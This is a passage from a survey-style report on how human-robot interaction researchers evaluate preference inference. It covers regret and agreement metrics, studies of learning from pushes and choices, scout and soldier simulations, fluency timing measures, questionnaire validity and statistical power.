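The tidy robot agrees with her in three choices out of four and the speedy robot in two. But the tidy robot's total regret is 1.6, compared with 1.4 for the speedy one, because its only mistake is a large one. The tidy robot does better on agreement but worse on regret, and the two tie on weight distance. A different set of choices could easily reverse the results for agreement and regret. Researchers who report either measure should therefore say how they picked the test choices, and ideally pick ones that resemble what the robot will face in use.

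Regret comes closest to measuring what the person cares about, but calculating it requires her true weights. Agreement requires only her choices, so it is the easiest of the three to use with real people. However, people are inconsistent, which limits how high agreement can be. In the noisy-rationality model with β at 1, the woman picks A over B in the original choice 83% of the time. If researchers ask her twice, her answers match only 72% of the time. A robot that knew her weights exactly would predict A and be right 83% of the time, which is more often than her own two answers match. An agreement of 80% may therefore be poor or close to perfect, depending on how consistent people are.

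Some robots assign probabilities to many possible sets of weights instead of keeping a single estimate. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, therefore average the distance from the true weights across all the sets, weighted by probability. If the robot gives the true weights (0.8, 0.2) a probability of 0.7 and the opposite weights (0.2, 0.8), which are 0.85 away, a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25. In their simulated grid, the methods with smaller distances also broadly earned more reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, found their error measures only weakly correlated, so how well distance predicts usefulness evidently depends on the task.

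Li and colleagues used only simulated humans, which let them vary how rational the human was using a parameter, β, where a higher value means a more rational human. At a β of 0.5, the robot never settled on the human's preferences. But it ended up less sure of the true preference at a β of 10 than at 5, which they attribute to highly rational humans being worse teachers.

### Learning from a push

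Researchers first had to find behaviour that carries enough information about preferences. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) used the pushes people give a robot arm. In its example, a robot carries a mug too high above the table and a person pushes its hand down. A conventional controller treats the push as a disturbance, so the arm rises again when she lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function.

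The robot first works out what path the person seems to want by bending its planned path in the direction of the push. It then compares the features of the two paths:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

Here, α is the size of the learning step, not the robot's share of control. Suppose α is 0.05 and the mug's height, added up along the path, is 30 for the planned path and 24 for the corrected one. The weight for height then changes by 0.05 × (24 − 30) = −0.3, so the robot penalizes height more and plans a lower route for the rest of the task.

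Bajcsy and colleagues assigned the objective themselves and showed participants the robot moving in the desired way. The robot then started with the wrong objective, and participants had to correct it with as little pushing as possible. The arm had to keep a cup upright in one task, stay close to the table in another, and avoid passing over a laptop in the third.

In all three, people used less total force and pushed for less time when the robot learned than when it returned to its original path. A later journal article, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), reports significantly less force, less interaction time and a lower task cost with learning. Task cost is the most informative of these measures because it scores the robot's motion by the assigned objective. Force and interaction time would also fall if the robot simply stayed at whatever height someone pushed it to, without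 learning why they pushed.

A new task could show whether the robot has learned that height is bad or has only stored a position. If it has learned that height is bad, it should also carry a different object low over a different table, whereas a stored position would not help it there. Bajcsy and colleagues were interested in getting the current task right, so this was not their question.

They also assume that the robot already has the relevant features. If someone pushes the arm down because it blocks her view of the television, a robot with no feature for that will attribute the push to a feature it does have, probably height. This couldn't happen in the experiment because the researchers had chosen both the features and the preference.

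### Learning from pairs of choices

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out that people find it difficult to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or the motion of an arm with many joints. People also find it difficult to give a motion a numerical score. In the paper's method, a person instead watches two motions and says which one she prefers.

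Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, or at least makes them less likely. When the woman chose option A, her weight for minutes had to be above about 0.71. The most useful next question divides the remaining range in half. The robot could offer her either 5 minutes or 29 things in their places, which would be worth the same to her if her weight were about 0.85. With her true weight of 0.8, the things are worth 5.8 and the minutes 4.0, so she picks the things and the range shrinks to between 0.71 and 0.85. Five more such questions would narrow the range to a width of less than 0.005, provided she always answered according to her weights. With more features, the possible weights fill a volume instead of a range, and the robot picks the question expected to remove the most of it.

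Sadigh and colleagues first tested the method in a driving simulation, where it converged on the desired reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions this way. They then ran a study with people and found that the reward functions learned for different participants were similar. This is plausible for driving, since nearly everyone wants to stay on the road. This similarity makes the study less informative about personal preferences, because a robot that used the average driver's weights for everyone might have done almost as well.

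In a simulation, researchers can measure how far the learned weights are from the true ones, but with real people the true weights are unknown, so they need another check. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about features to the choices between motions, and it tests the result by letting people judge it. In a laboratory study of driving style, participants preferred the car that had learned from the richer questions to the one that had learned only from choices. Participants can see what they are judging, but the judgement is relative, so the preferred car may still drive in a way they would never choose. Two cars with quite different weights may also look identical on an empty road.

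A choice between two motions also conveys at most one bit of information, so learning many weights this way takes a lot of questions. Demonstrations contain more information but are often of poor quality. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) combined choices with demonstrations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, and tested the combination on a physical robot with 15 participants.

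### One commander and three scouts

Pushing a robot or making choices doesn't show the person what the robot has inferred. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured both how well the robots inferred a person's values and how well the person could read the robots' estimate. The paper uses "values" to mean the weights a person gives to competing aims, which count as preferences in this report.

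Participants played a browser game as the commander of three virtual scouts, which had to find a safe path between opposite corners of a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts could see only what was near them. Their four aims were to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect resources. These aims compete. For example, a detour to collect gold takes extra time.

Yuan and colleagues assigned each participant one of seven value functions, each of which divided 100% among four aims. Four of the functions had one dominant aim, two had two equally important aims, and one valued everything except resources. The participant could see the percentages on the screen throughout the game, but the scouts could not and started by giving each aim 25%.

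In each round, each of the three scouts proposed a route, and the participant accepted or rejected it. A scout whose route was rejected replanned using the updated estimate but did not ask again. Yuan and colleagues introduced this rule so that people couldn't steer the scouts by rejecting routes until they got the one they wanted.

The scouts learned from the answers using two assumptions. The first was that people are more likely to accept a route that serves their values. The second was that people choose their combination of answers to teach the scouts, much like the pedagogic human of Fisac and colleagues, so the scouts compared the combination they received with the seven others the person could have given.

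The scouts always proposed the plan they currently rated best, whereas the robot of Sadigh and colleagues looked for the most informative question. Yuan and colleagues chose this approach because they feared that very uncertain proposals would make the robots look unreliable. Proposing the best plan also shows people what the scouts have understood. If the commander mainly wants to investigate the suspicious devices and all three proposed routes avoid them, she can see that something is wrong.

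The three experimental groups differed only in what the scouts told them:

- the proposal-only group saw the route and a sentence such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory"
- the brief-explanation group also read what the route was good for, for example that it was among the fastest 1% of the routes considered
- the full-explanation group also learned the costs, such as less exploration, and how the scouts' estimate of the values was changing.

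### How well the scouts and the commanders understood each other

Yuan and colleagues ranked the four aims by importance, once with the true values and once with the estimated ones, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ instead of weight distance. Four aims form six pairs. If there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones −1, and unrelated ones about 0.

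The scouts' estimates reached a τ of about 0.2 in the proposal-only group, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Without ties, these values correspond to 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5 of the six pairs in the right order, compared with 3 by chance. The explanations were addressed to the people, but they helped the scouts a good deal. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

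The scouts converged on the user's values after 25% of the game, which was about four of the roughly 16 rounds in which participants gave feedback, or a dozen accept-or-reject answers. Convergence means only that the score had stopped rising, and in the proposal-only group it stopped at a level not far above chance.

A ranking also leaves out how much more important one aim is than another. The tidy and speedy robots would both have scored a perfect 1, because both rank minutes above things, although the tidy robot chose an option worth 1.6 less than the right one. Yuan and colleagues knew everyone's true values, so they could have calculated regret. They leave the effect of alignment on task performance to future work.

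To measure how well people understood the scouts, the study had participants set four sliders every two rounds to what they thought the scouts' current estimate was. Participants' answers converged on the actual estimate halfway through the game with full explanations, and 75% of the way through with brief ones. Answers in the proposal-only group did not improve, so watching what the robots did was apparently not enough to work out what they had inferred.

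A simpler way to do well on this measure is to assume that the scouts have understood everything and enter one's own assigned values. This would score about 0.2 in the proposal-only group and 0.4 to 0.5 in the others, because the scouts' estimates were better there. Part of the advantage of explanations may come from this. But it can't easily account for the difference between brief and full explanations, because the scouts' estimates were about equally good in those two groups.

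Brief explanations helped people give useful feedback about as much as full ones did, but left them with a less accurate idea of what the scouts had inferred. Yuan and colleagues offer two possible reasons. People may have had no attention left for the extra detail while following three scouts on a map. Or they may not have needed it, because with only eight possible combinations of answers, they could find the best one without understanding the scouts very well. An explanation can therefore improve the interaction without making people better at judging whether the robot has understood them.

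Trust didn't follow either measure and did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the scouts understood people in the proposal-only group much less well. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so people had little reason to distrust them.

The sample was fairly large for this field. Of 167 students who passed a test on the rules, 19 failed attention checks during the game. Yuan and colleagues then removed another 13 as outliers because alignment in their games was unusually high or low, which left 135, or 45 per group. Seven of the 13 came from the full-explanation group, four from the proposal-only group and two from the brief-explanation group. Removing people based on the outcome being measured can make the groups look more uniform than they were. It can also hide games in which the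 robots badly misread someone, which a designer would want to know about.

All the groups used the same learning program, so the experiment is good evidence about explanations, but it doesn't show whether the scouts learned better because of the assumption that people teach.

### When people keep their own preferences

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023) let participants decide for themselves what mattered, so, as they write, "there is no true reward function" in the experiment. The robot's reward weights may differ from the participant's, and the researchers measure what happens when the robot adopts the participant's weights.

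Participants guided a soldier through 40 sites in a virtual town where gunmen might be hiding. Before each site, a drone reported the chance of a threat and a program recommended either sending in an armoured robot first or going in without it. The armoured robot took about 15 seconds to arrive. If the soldier went in without it and there was a threat, the soldier lost 5 points of health. The program had to learn only one weight, which was how much the participant cared about health compared with time.

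The weight a person gives to health changes the advice considerably. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which an injury and a delay each deduct 10 points before weighting. If the weight for health is w, the protection of the armoured robot is worth the delay whenever the chance of a threat is above (1 − w)/w. This threshold is 25% for someone with a weight of 0.8 and 67% for someone with a weight of 0.6. At 0.5, it is 100%, so the program would not recommend protection unless a threat was certain.

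Every participant worked with three versions of the program. One assumed that the participant had the same weights as the program. Another learned the participant's weights but used them only to predict the participant's behaviour and trust. The adaptive version learned the weights and based its recommendations on them.

Bhat and colleagues had no true weights to compare against, so they measured trust, how often people followed the recommendations, whether they would rely on the program in future, their workload and the team's performance. To measure performance, they asked people before each mission to set a slider between saving health and saving time, and weighted the result accordingly. Someone who set health at 0.8 and finished with 60% of health and 30% of the time left would score 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54. Someone who set health at 0.2 would score 36 for the same result.

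The slider could also have served as an imperfect ground truth for the inferred weight. People who say they care mostly about health may take risks once the clock is running, and it isn't obvious whether the slider or their behaviour then shows what they really prefer.

In the first experiment, with 30 participants, the program started from the typical weights of people who had done the task before. In the second, with 24 other participants, it initially treated all weights as equally likely. Trust is on a scale from 0 to 1, and workload is on a scale from 0 to 100.

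| | Own weights, no learning | Learns but keeps own weights | Adopts the person's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, typical weights at the start | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Average trust, no information at the start | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40), no information | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload, no information | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Performance, no information | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

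Personal alignment raised trust only in the second experiment. People trusted the adaptive program no more there than in the first, but they trusted the others much less, because those were now stuck with a poor starting assumption. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), an earlier version of the study with 12 participants, Bhat and colleagues say that the non-adaptive programs also took their fixed weights from this uninformed assumption. The adaptive program therefore gained trust only relative to programs whose weights suited few people. Learning each person's weights had no measurable benefit over using typical ones. People were in fact less willing to rely on the adaptive program in future than on the one that did not learn, perhaps because it was less predictable, as Bhat and colleagues suggest.

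The participants were all students at one university, and most people care more about the soldier's health than about a few seconds. Typical weights will suit a group like this better than they would suit users of a household robot, who may disagree completely about how tidy a kitchen should be.

Higher trust also didn't come with significantly better performance in either experiment. Bhat and colleagues think that people had enough information to decide for themselves, whatever the program recommended. The adaptive program learned to recommend what they would have done anyway, and they followed it more often and trusted it more. This may be a benefit, since their workload fell. But a program that simply agreed with people would produce much the same pattern, so measuring trust can't replace checking the advice itself.

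Trust also affects the inference. The program assumes that people follow a recommendation with a probability equal to their trust, t, and otherwise decide for themselves according to the noisy-rationality model. If they would choose the recommended action with probability q when deciding for themselves, the chance that they take it is t + (1 − t)q. For example, q might be 0.9 for a cautious person and 0.1 for a daring one. If trust is 0.2, the cautious person is 3.3 times as likely as the daring one to accept the recommendation, but if trust is 0.9, only 1.09 times as likely. The daring person is nine times as likely to reject it at any level of trust. A program that people trust can therefore learn almost nothing from their agreement, and may keep a wrong estimate for a long time because people rarely reject its recommendations.

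The 2024 simulation by Bhat and colleagues suggests that trust and alignment don't always go together. When threats were rare, trust stayed high even if the robot's weights differed from the simulated person's. When the robot and the simulated person were both extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their weights matched. The robot judged its advice by what would probably happen, while the simulated person judged it by what did happen, so advice to use the armoured robot seemed too cautious whenever that robot turned out not to be needed. The simulated person's trust followed a formula, which real people's trust may not. The human experiment in the same publication has the same results as the 24-person experiment above, so it doesn't add independent support.

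### Assigned preferences and people's own

With assigned preferences, researchers know the true weights and can calculate distance, agreement and regret. Assigned preferences can also be a harder test than volunteers' own in one respect, because researchers can include unusual ones. Few volunteers would arrive at the scout game caring about everything except resources. Testing the robot on such preferences helps show whether it can recognise only common ones, in which case it isn't learning much from the individual.

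Assigned preferences are easier to infer in another respect, because the researchers describe them in the robot's own features. The commander sees percentages for the same four aims that the scouts use, so the scouts can always represent the correct answer. A person's own preferences may depend on something the robot has no feature for, such as whether a vase belonged to her grandmother. Participants also have nothing at stake in assigned weights, and may struggle to turn "25% exploration" into an answer about a particular route.

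People's own preferences are what matter once a robot is in use, but researchers have only indirect evidence of them. Measures of trust and workload are useful, but they don't show that the inferred weights are right. It is better to test whether the weights predict choices that weren't used to infer them, or to run a blind comparison in which people choose between a robot with their own inferred weights and one with a stranger's. If they can't tell the difference, or don't prefer their own, the robot has probably learned what most people want. A study could first assign weights to participants, to measure how accurately the method recovers them, and then let the same participants use the robot with their own preferences.

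Experiments can also test whether a learned preference carries over to new tasks. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* that robots should not only complete tasks but also apply what they have learned about a person to future situations. For this purpose, they built a benchmark of everyday household activities, with feedback that includes direct instructions and the adjustments people make, intentionally or not, in daily life. Someone who moves a cup away from the edge of a shelf may want all fragile things kept away from edges, or may want that cup within reach. The robot would treat the cup correctly under either reading, so researchers need to test it with another object to find out which one it has learned.

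Returning to the same people after a week or a month would be a different test, because preferences change and people don't always repeat their own choices. Researchers would need to repeat some of the original questions as well as ask new ones. If the woman with the table now prefers option B and the robot still carries out A, her answer to the repeated question can show, or at least suggest, whether the robot misread her from the start or she has since changed her mind.

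## What participants report, and how smoothly the team works

When researchers have no true preference to compare with a robot's estimate, they often ask participants whether the robot seemed to understand them, or measure how smoothly the two worked together. Many use questions and timing measures that Hoffman compiled in a 2019 article on fluency. Researchers can collect these without knowing the person's goal, so a good score doesn't prove that the robot inferred the goal correctly.

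### Four timing measures on one task

Suppose the woman and the robot lay a table for two in 20 seconds. The robot brings the plates and takes the empty tray away, while she adds napkins and cutlery.

| Seconds | Robot | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | brings the first plate | folds napkins |
| 3–6 | brings the first plate | idle |
| 6–8 | idle | idle |
| 8–12 | brings the second plate | lays the first place |
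| 12–13 | brings the second plate | idle |
| 13–14 | brings the second plate | lays the second place |
| 14–17 | idle | lays the second place |
| 17–18 | idle | idle |
| 18–20 | takes the tray away | idle |

*Human idle time* is the share of the task during which the person does nothing, here 45% (9 seconds). *Robot idle time* is the same share for the robot, 30% (6 seconds). *Concurrent activity* is the share during which both are active, 40% (8 seconds).

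*Functional delay* is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's next action, where the second depends on the first. The first plate arrives at 6 seconds and she starts on that place at 8, a delay of 2 seconds. She starts on the second place at 13, one second before its plate arrives, so that delay is −1 second. She finishes at 17 and the robot takes the tray at 18, a delay of 1 second. The total is 2 seconds, or 10% of the task. Because early starts cancel out late ones, a team that often starts too early and too late can have the same total as a team with good timing.

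Isaacson, Rice and Boerkoel's *MAD-TN* treats a negative delay as a sign that one partner anticipated the other. It proposes two more measures. *Concurrent inactivity* is the time both partners are idle, which is 3 seconds in this example. *Resource delay* is the time from when one partner is ready to use something until it becomes available. The woman is ready for the first plate at 3 seconds and it arrives at 6, so its resource delay is 3 seconds.

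A robot that works out early which place she will lay next can have the plate ready and reduce these delays. But one that sets off with a new plate every eight seconds would produce the same results if she works at that pace.

### The questionnaire and how well it was built

Hoffman's fluency scale has eight statements that people agree or disagree with, such as "the human-robot team worked fluently together" and "the robot was unintelligent". None of them is about whether the robot knew what the person wanted. Statements about that usually belong to a separate group called *working alliance*, a concept from psychotherapy research. *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators* (2020) uses "The system perceives accurately what my goals are" and, scored in reverse, "The system does not understand what I am trying to accomplish".

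Researchers choose which of these statements to use and how to group them. The 2020 study counts a statement about working towards "mutually agreed upon goals" as part of working alliance, while *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (2022) counts it as predictability. Malik and colleagues shortened two of the scales and reworded a third for an on-screen experiment. Two studies can therefore report scores under the same name after asking different questions.

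*Enhancing team performance with transfer-learning during real-world human-robot collaboration* (2022) combines two statements about understanding the person's goals with three about confidence, trust and confusion, and reports an α (usually called Cronbach's α) of 0.73 for the five. α measures how closely people's answers to different statements go together, and researchers often accept anything above 0.7. With five statements, 0.73 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.35 between pairs of statements. So a person's total could easily be high because she trusted the robot, even if she thought it often mistook her goal.

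In George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, experts rate such questionnaires against a checklist. The entry *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* gives Hoffman's scale 6 of 13 points (46%). The scale gets credit for a definition of fluency, enough participants for the number of statements, full lists of the initial and final statements, a measure of reliability and a test of validity.

Most of the missing points concern the choice of statements. The reviewers found no account of how Hoffman generated the statements or why he dropped some of them. They also found no factor analysis, which shows whether the eight statements measure one thing or several by examining which answers rise and fall together. They judged that the final statements do not capture fluency as Hoffman defines it, in terms of precise timing and well-coordinated actions. Only two of the eight statements mention fluency,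 and the others concern qualities such as intelligence, trustworthiness and commitment. A robot could therefore get a higher total by seeming more intelligent, even if its timing stayed the same.

Paliga and Pollak (2021), in *Development and validation of the fluency in human-robot interaction scale*, later built and validated a questionnaire that treats the human, the robot and the team as separate sources of fluency. But researchers still use parts of the older scales. *Learning to Assist* (2026) used fluency questions, along with interviews, to evaluate robots controlled by a new kind of model that turns images and language into actions.

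### Do the timings match what people feel?

Hoffman tested his four measures by showing online viewers a simulated person and robot taking turns at a task. Fluency ratings correlated most strongly with functional delay. They also correlated with human idle time, but not with robot idle time or concurrent activity. Surprisingly, viewers rated the team as more fluent when the human was idle for longer. Hoffman suggested they might have seen the idle time as a chance to rest.

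In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, Weiss, Jacotin and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with videos of a real person and a real robot arm. They expected the same results for Hoffman's four measures. They also expected ratings to fall when both partners were idle for longer, and to rise when each object was ready close to when someone needed it. Online workers in the United States watched sets of three videos that differed in one or two of the timings, and rated the eight statements after each video. Between 49 and 53 people rated each set.

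The table shows how many of the eight statements gave any evidence of a difference between the videos. The Bayes factor measures how much better the answers fit the assumption that the videos made a difference than the assumption that they made none. Values above 1 are evidence of a difference, and Weiss and colleagues call values above 10 strong evidence.

| What varied | Range across the videos | Statements affected | Largest Bayes factor |
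|---|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | 73% to 86% | 1 of 8 | 6.7 |
| Functional delay | −5% to 8% | 2 of 8 | 1.5 |
| Robot idle time | 44% to 53% | 2 of 8 | 2.1 |
| Concurrent activity and inactivity | 28% to 49% active, 3% to 5% inactive | 1 of 8 | 18.5 |
| Resource delay | 6% to 24% | 1 of 8 | 2.1 |

Only 7 of the 40 comparisons gave evidence of a difference, and only one gave strong evidence. Viewers agreed more that the team "worked fluently together" when the partners were active together for longer. The partners also spent less time inactive together, so the experiment can't show which of the two changes mattered. As expected, viewers rated the robot as slightly more cooperative and helpful when functional delays were shorter, but the evidence was very weak.

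The effect of human idle time did not reappear. Idle time affected agreement with only one statement, that the human was the most important team member, and agreement was highest when the human was least idle. Weiss and colleagues describe this as mostly in line with earlier findings, but by their own account, Hoffman did find a correlation. Their result is better described as a failure to replicate his, though it is fairly weak evidence against it. The human was idle for at least 73% of every video, so viewers may not have noticed the differences. They also only watched someone else wait, which is less annoying than waiting oneself.

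In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (Gupte, Suissa and Edan, 2023), thirty people repeatedly chose between two ways for a robot to hand them an object, much as an optician's customer compares lenses, until the speed, position and grip suited them. The researchers compared five handovers before this tuning with five after it, and report that fluency increased. The comparison can't show which change helped, because speed, position and grip had all been adjusted by then. Participants had also done about 40 handovers in between, so practice may explain part of the gain. Concurrent activity was of little use as a measure in this task, because the researchers had programmed fixed delays into the robot and the two partners were hardly ever active at the same time.

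Some evidence suggests that human idle time makes teamwork feel worse. In *Physiological Indicators of Fluency and Engagement during Sequential and Simultaneous Modes* (2023), 24 people sorted materials with a robot, either taking turns or working at the same time. Participants found simultaneous work more fluent and engaging, mainly because they spent less time idle, according to the study. But working at the same time may also feel more like teamwork, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of waiting.

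Observers in *Designing for Difference* (2025) responded best to a medium level of fluency, possibly because the robot seemed dominant or intrusive at the highest level.

### Why someone is idle

The table-laying example shows why human idle time is hard to interpret. For 3 of her 9 idle seconds, the woman is waiting for the first plate. For another 2, the plate is there but she has not started on it. She then pauses for 1 second before starting on the second place, and for the last 3 she has finished and the robot is clearing up. The first 3 seconds are a drawback for her and the last 3 are a benefit, but human idle time adds them together. She would be idle 100% of the time if the robot did all the work, and also if it never brought the first plate.

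Resource delay helps separate these cases because it counts only the time when she is ready and the plate is not. But she may also be idle because she is watching the robot to make sure it doesn't hit her. Researchers would have to examine the video or ask her to find out whether she was watching the robot or resting.

Robot idle time has a similar problem. In *Comparative Performance of Human and Mobile Robotic Assistants in Collaborative Fetch-and-Deliver Tasks* (Unhelkar, Siu and Shah, 2014), 24 people built a toy model while a human and a mobile robot took turns delivering the parts. Over two deliveries, the human assistant waited an average total of 1.0 second for the participant to reach for the parts, and the robot waited 3.8 seconds.

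People had noticed the robot, turning to look at it 9.0 seconds before it arrived, compared with 1.8 seconds for the human assistant. They apparently didn't mind keeping it waiting. One wrote, "I think I made it wait till I'm done", and added that this was less stressful. Fluency ratings for the two assistants did not differ significantly. In a factory where the robot serves five workers, its wait wastes time, but it isn't a sign that the robot misunderstood anyone.

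### Human pairs as a yardstick

The human assistant in Unhelkar and colleagues' study also provided a standard of comparison, which most fluency studies lack. If participants rate a robot 3.3 out of 5, readers can't tell whether that is good without knowing how the participants would rate a person doing the same job.

*Haptic Communication in Human-Human and Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, by Allen, Rogers and Short at Tufts University, compared human and robot partners in a task where two partners carry a board. Thirty-four people took part, in 17 pairs. In each pair, the leader held a card showing a path with six legs, while the follower wore a blindfold and had to sense the next movement through the board. Both kept silent. Each person also did the task with a robot, in the same role but with new paths, and half worked with the robot first.

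After three paths with each partner, participants rated how fluent the work had been from 1 to 5:

| Participant's role | With a human partner | With the robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 4.29 | 2.63 | 1.67 |
| Follower | 3.71 | 3.31 | 0.39 |

The blindfolded followers did not give even human partners the top score, so the robot leader's 3.31 was fairly close to a human leader's score. The robot did much worse as a follower, the role in which it had to respond to the person's intentions. Allen and colleagues call the human pairs significantly more fluent but give no test statistic. Practice may explain a little of the difference in the leaders' ratings, because 10 of the 17 leaders worked with the robot first.

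The robot did not infer the leaders' plans. It moved its arm in response to the force on the board and ignored forces below 2 newtons, so some leaders pushed, felt no response, pushed harder and overshot. Their low ratings may therefore reflect clumsy movement as well as the robot's lack of information about the plan. Giving the robot the path in advance, as in an oracle condition, would show how much each contributed to the gap.

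The study also compared fluency ratings with task time, which researchers often use as a stand-in for fluency. In human pairs, the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.09). Allen and colleagues suggest using the smoothness of the board's motion instead, because abrupt changes in acceleration were significantly related to low ratings, but that correlation was only −0.13. When people led the robot, the correlation between time and rating was stronger, at −0.24, but narrowly missed significance, probably because there were fewer trials. These correlations are too weak for either measure to replace asking people.

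*Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) compares human-robot pairs with human pairs from two earlier studies. People rated their freedom to move as they wanted at 2.53 out of 5 with the robot and at 3.78 and 4.41 with human partners. Over 60% found the robot too slow. The ratings come from different people in different experiments, so the comparison is weaker than if the same people had worked with both kinds of partner.

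Even a careful comparison with human partners reflects participants' beliefs about their partner as well as the partner's skill. Allen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Reed and Peshkin in which people finished a physical task faster with a robot when they mistakenly believed it was a person. Participants may also rate another volunteer more kindly than a machine.

### What "the robot understood me" measures

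In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026) tested perceived understanding unusually clearly, although that was not their main aim. They asked 18 people to build a tower of coloured toy bricks from memory, with some of the bricks out of reach. One version of the robot fetched bricks and named colours only on request, while another brought bricks and pointed out mistakes without being asked. A hidden operator controlled the robot in both versions, but participants believed it worked by itself.

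The same human intelligence was therefore behind both robots. But participants' agreement that the robot was accurate in perceiving their "needs/actions/commands" rose from 6.1 out of 7 when it waited for requests to 6.7 when it acted without being asked, a statistically significant difference. The second robot had more chances to show what its operator had noticed, so the rating seems to reflect the understanding a robot displays. A robot that infers a goal correctly but sensibly waits before acting could score lower than one that acts at once.

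Participants were also poor judges of their own performance, and people who don't notice a mistake they've made can't tell that the robot missed it too. Working alone, participants estimated that they had made 12 errors in total, but they had made 6. With the robot that helped only on request, they estimated 6 but had made 10.

Ratings in Liu and colleagues' online game suggest that a robot's speed may also affect how well people think it understands them. But speed can't be the whole explanation. People in Arreghini and colleagues' experiment finished fastest without help, yet all but one preferred a robot that helped.

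Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, found that collaboration was more fluent when the robot's movements clearly showed its goal. Such movements help the person understand the robot, but the robot need not have inferred anything about her. Explanations can have a similar effect. In the scout game, they helped people work out what the scouts had inferred.

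Politeness matters too. One participant in Unhelkar and colleagues' experiment liked the human assistant because he said thank you. Most participants also have little experience with robots, so their ratings may partly reflect curiosity that would fade within a week. People who have guessed which robot the researchers built may rate it higher to be helpful. Researchers can reduce this effect by giving the robots neutral names and not revealing which is the new one. These influences matter mainly when they affect some robots more than others, which is a risk because a new inference method often also makes a robot faster or more talkative.

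One reply is that it matters in itself whether people feel understood. A person who doesn't trust a robot will override it even when it has inferred her goal correctly, as some participants did in the shared-autonomy experiments. She then gets little benefit from the inference. *Integrating intention-based systems in human-robot interaction* (2023), a review of 59 studies, argues that trust strongly affects whether people adopt robots that infer intentions, but finds that this trust is "not well studied".

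This is a good reason to measure perceived understanding, but not as a substitute for accuracy. If a robot has inferred the wrong goal but the person feels understood, she may stop watching for errors and correct the robot too late. Designers need people to feel understood when the robot is right and to notice when it is wrong.

Very few studies correlate how accurately participants think a robot inferred what they wanted with how accurately it actually did. Most compare participants' average ratings of whole robots, which usually differ in speed as well as accuracy.

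To check directly whether people can tell when a robot has understood them, researchers could stop after each trial, ask the person what she thinks the robot believed she wanted, and compare her answer with the logged belief. They would need to report the robot's failures separately, because overall agreement doesn't show whether a person notices them. Suppose the robot is right in 8 of 10 trials. A person who always says it understood her matches the log in 8 trials but notices neither failure. A person who notices one failure but wrongly doubts the robot in one other trial also matches the log in 8.

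## Who takes part, how many, and whether results repeat

A typical laboratory experiment has 10 to 25 participants, few enough that one robot can do better than another by chance, or a real advantage can go unnoticed. Who the participants are also matters, because students on a robotics campus may handle a joystick quite differently from the people the robot is meant for.

### How many people a comparison needs

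*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size, if that difference exists. Detecting a difference usually means finding a statistically significant result, one that would occur less than 5% of the time if the robots were equally good. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power.

Suppose a new inference method saves people an average of 5 seconds per task, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds across people. Researchers need about 34 people to detect that saving with 80% power in a within-subjects comparison. With 12 people, the number in the shared-autonomy study by Fu and colleagues, they would detect it only about 35% of the time. Twelve people give 80% power only if the average saving is at least about 9 seconds, or 0.9 standard deviations.

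Small studies that find a difference also tend to exaggerate it. With 12 people and the same spread, the measured saving has to reach about 6.4 seconds to be significant. If researchers publish only significant results, the published saving will be higher than the true 5 seconds, and a second team that plans its study around it will recruit too few people.

Twelve people are enough for some findings. Nearly everyone in that study preferred the new method, which would almost never happen by chance. The finding that the new method took about as long as plain teleoperation is much less certain, because a study of 12 people could easily miss a difference of half a standard deviation.

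*Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) checked how often researchers do power analyses. Of the 68 papers it found at two recent robotics conferences that compared at least two conditions with human participants, five reported a power analysis, and only three of those had done it before collecting data.

Bartlett and colleagues also work through an example comparing a robot tutor with a human one. To detect a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, researchers need 152 people if each person meets one tutor, but only 40 if everyone meets both. They think some studies with too few people should still go ahead, since some groups, such as very old people, are hard to recruit. But they want researchers to report the statistical power of these studies and draw cautious conclusions.

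Power can also differ between measures in the same study. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) had 25 participants and, according to its retrospective analysis, a 41% chance of clearly supporting its main hypothesis. For one questionnaire measure in a follow-up experiment, the figure was 90%. These figures are rough because a retrospective analysis usually relies on the effects the study happened to find. Bartlett and colleagues warn that power calculated this way adds little to the significance test.

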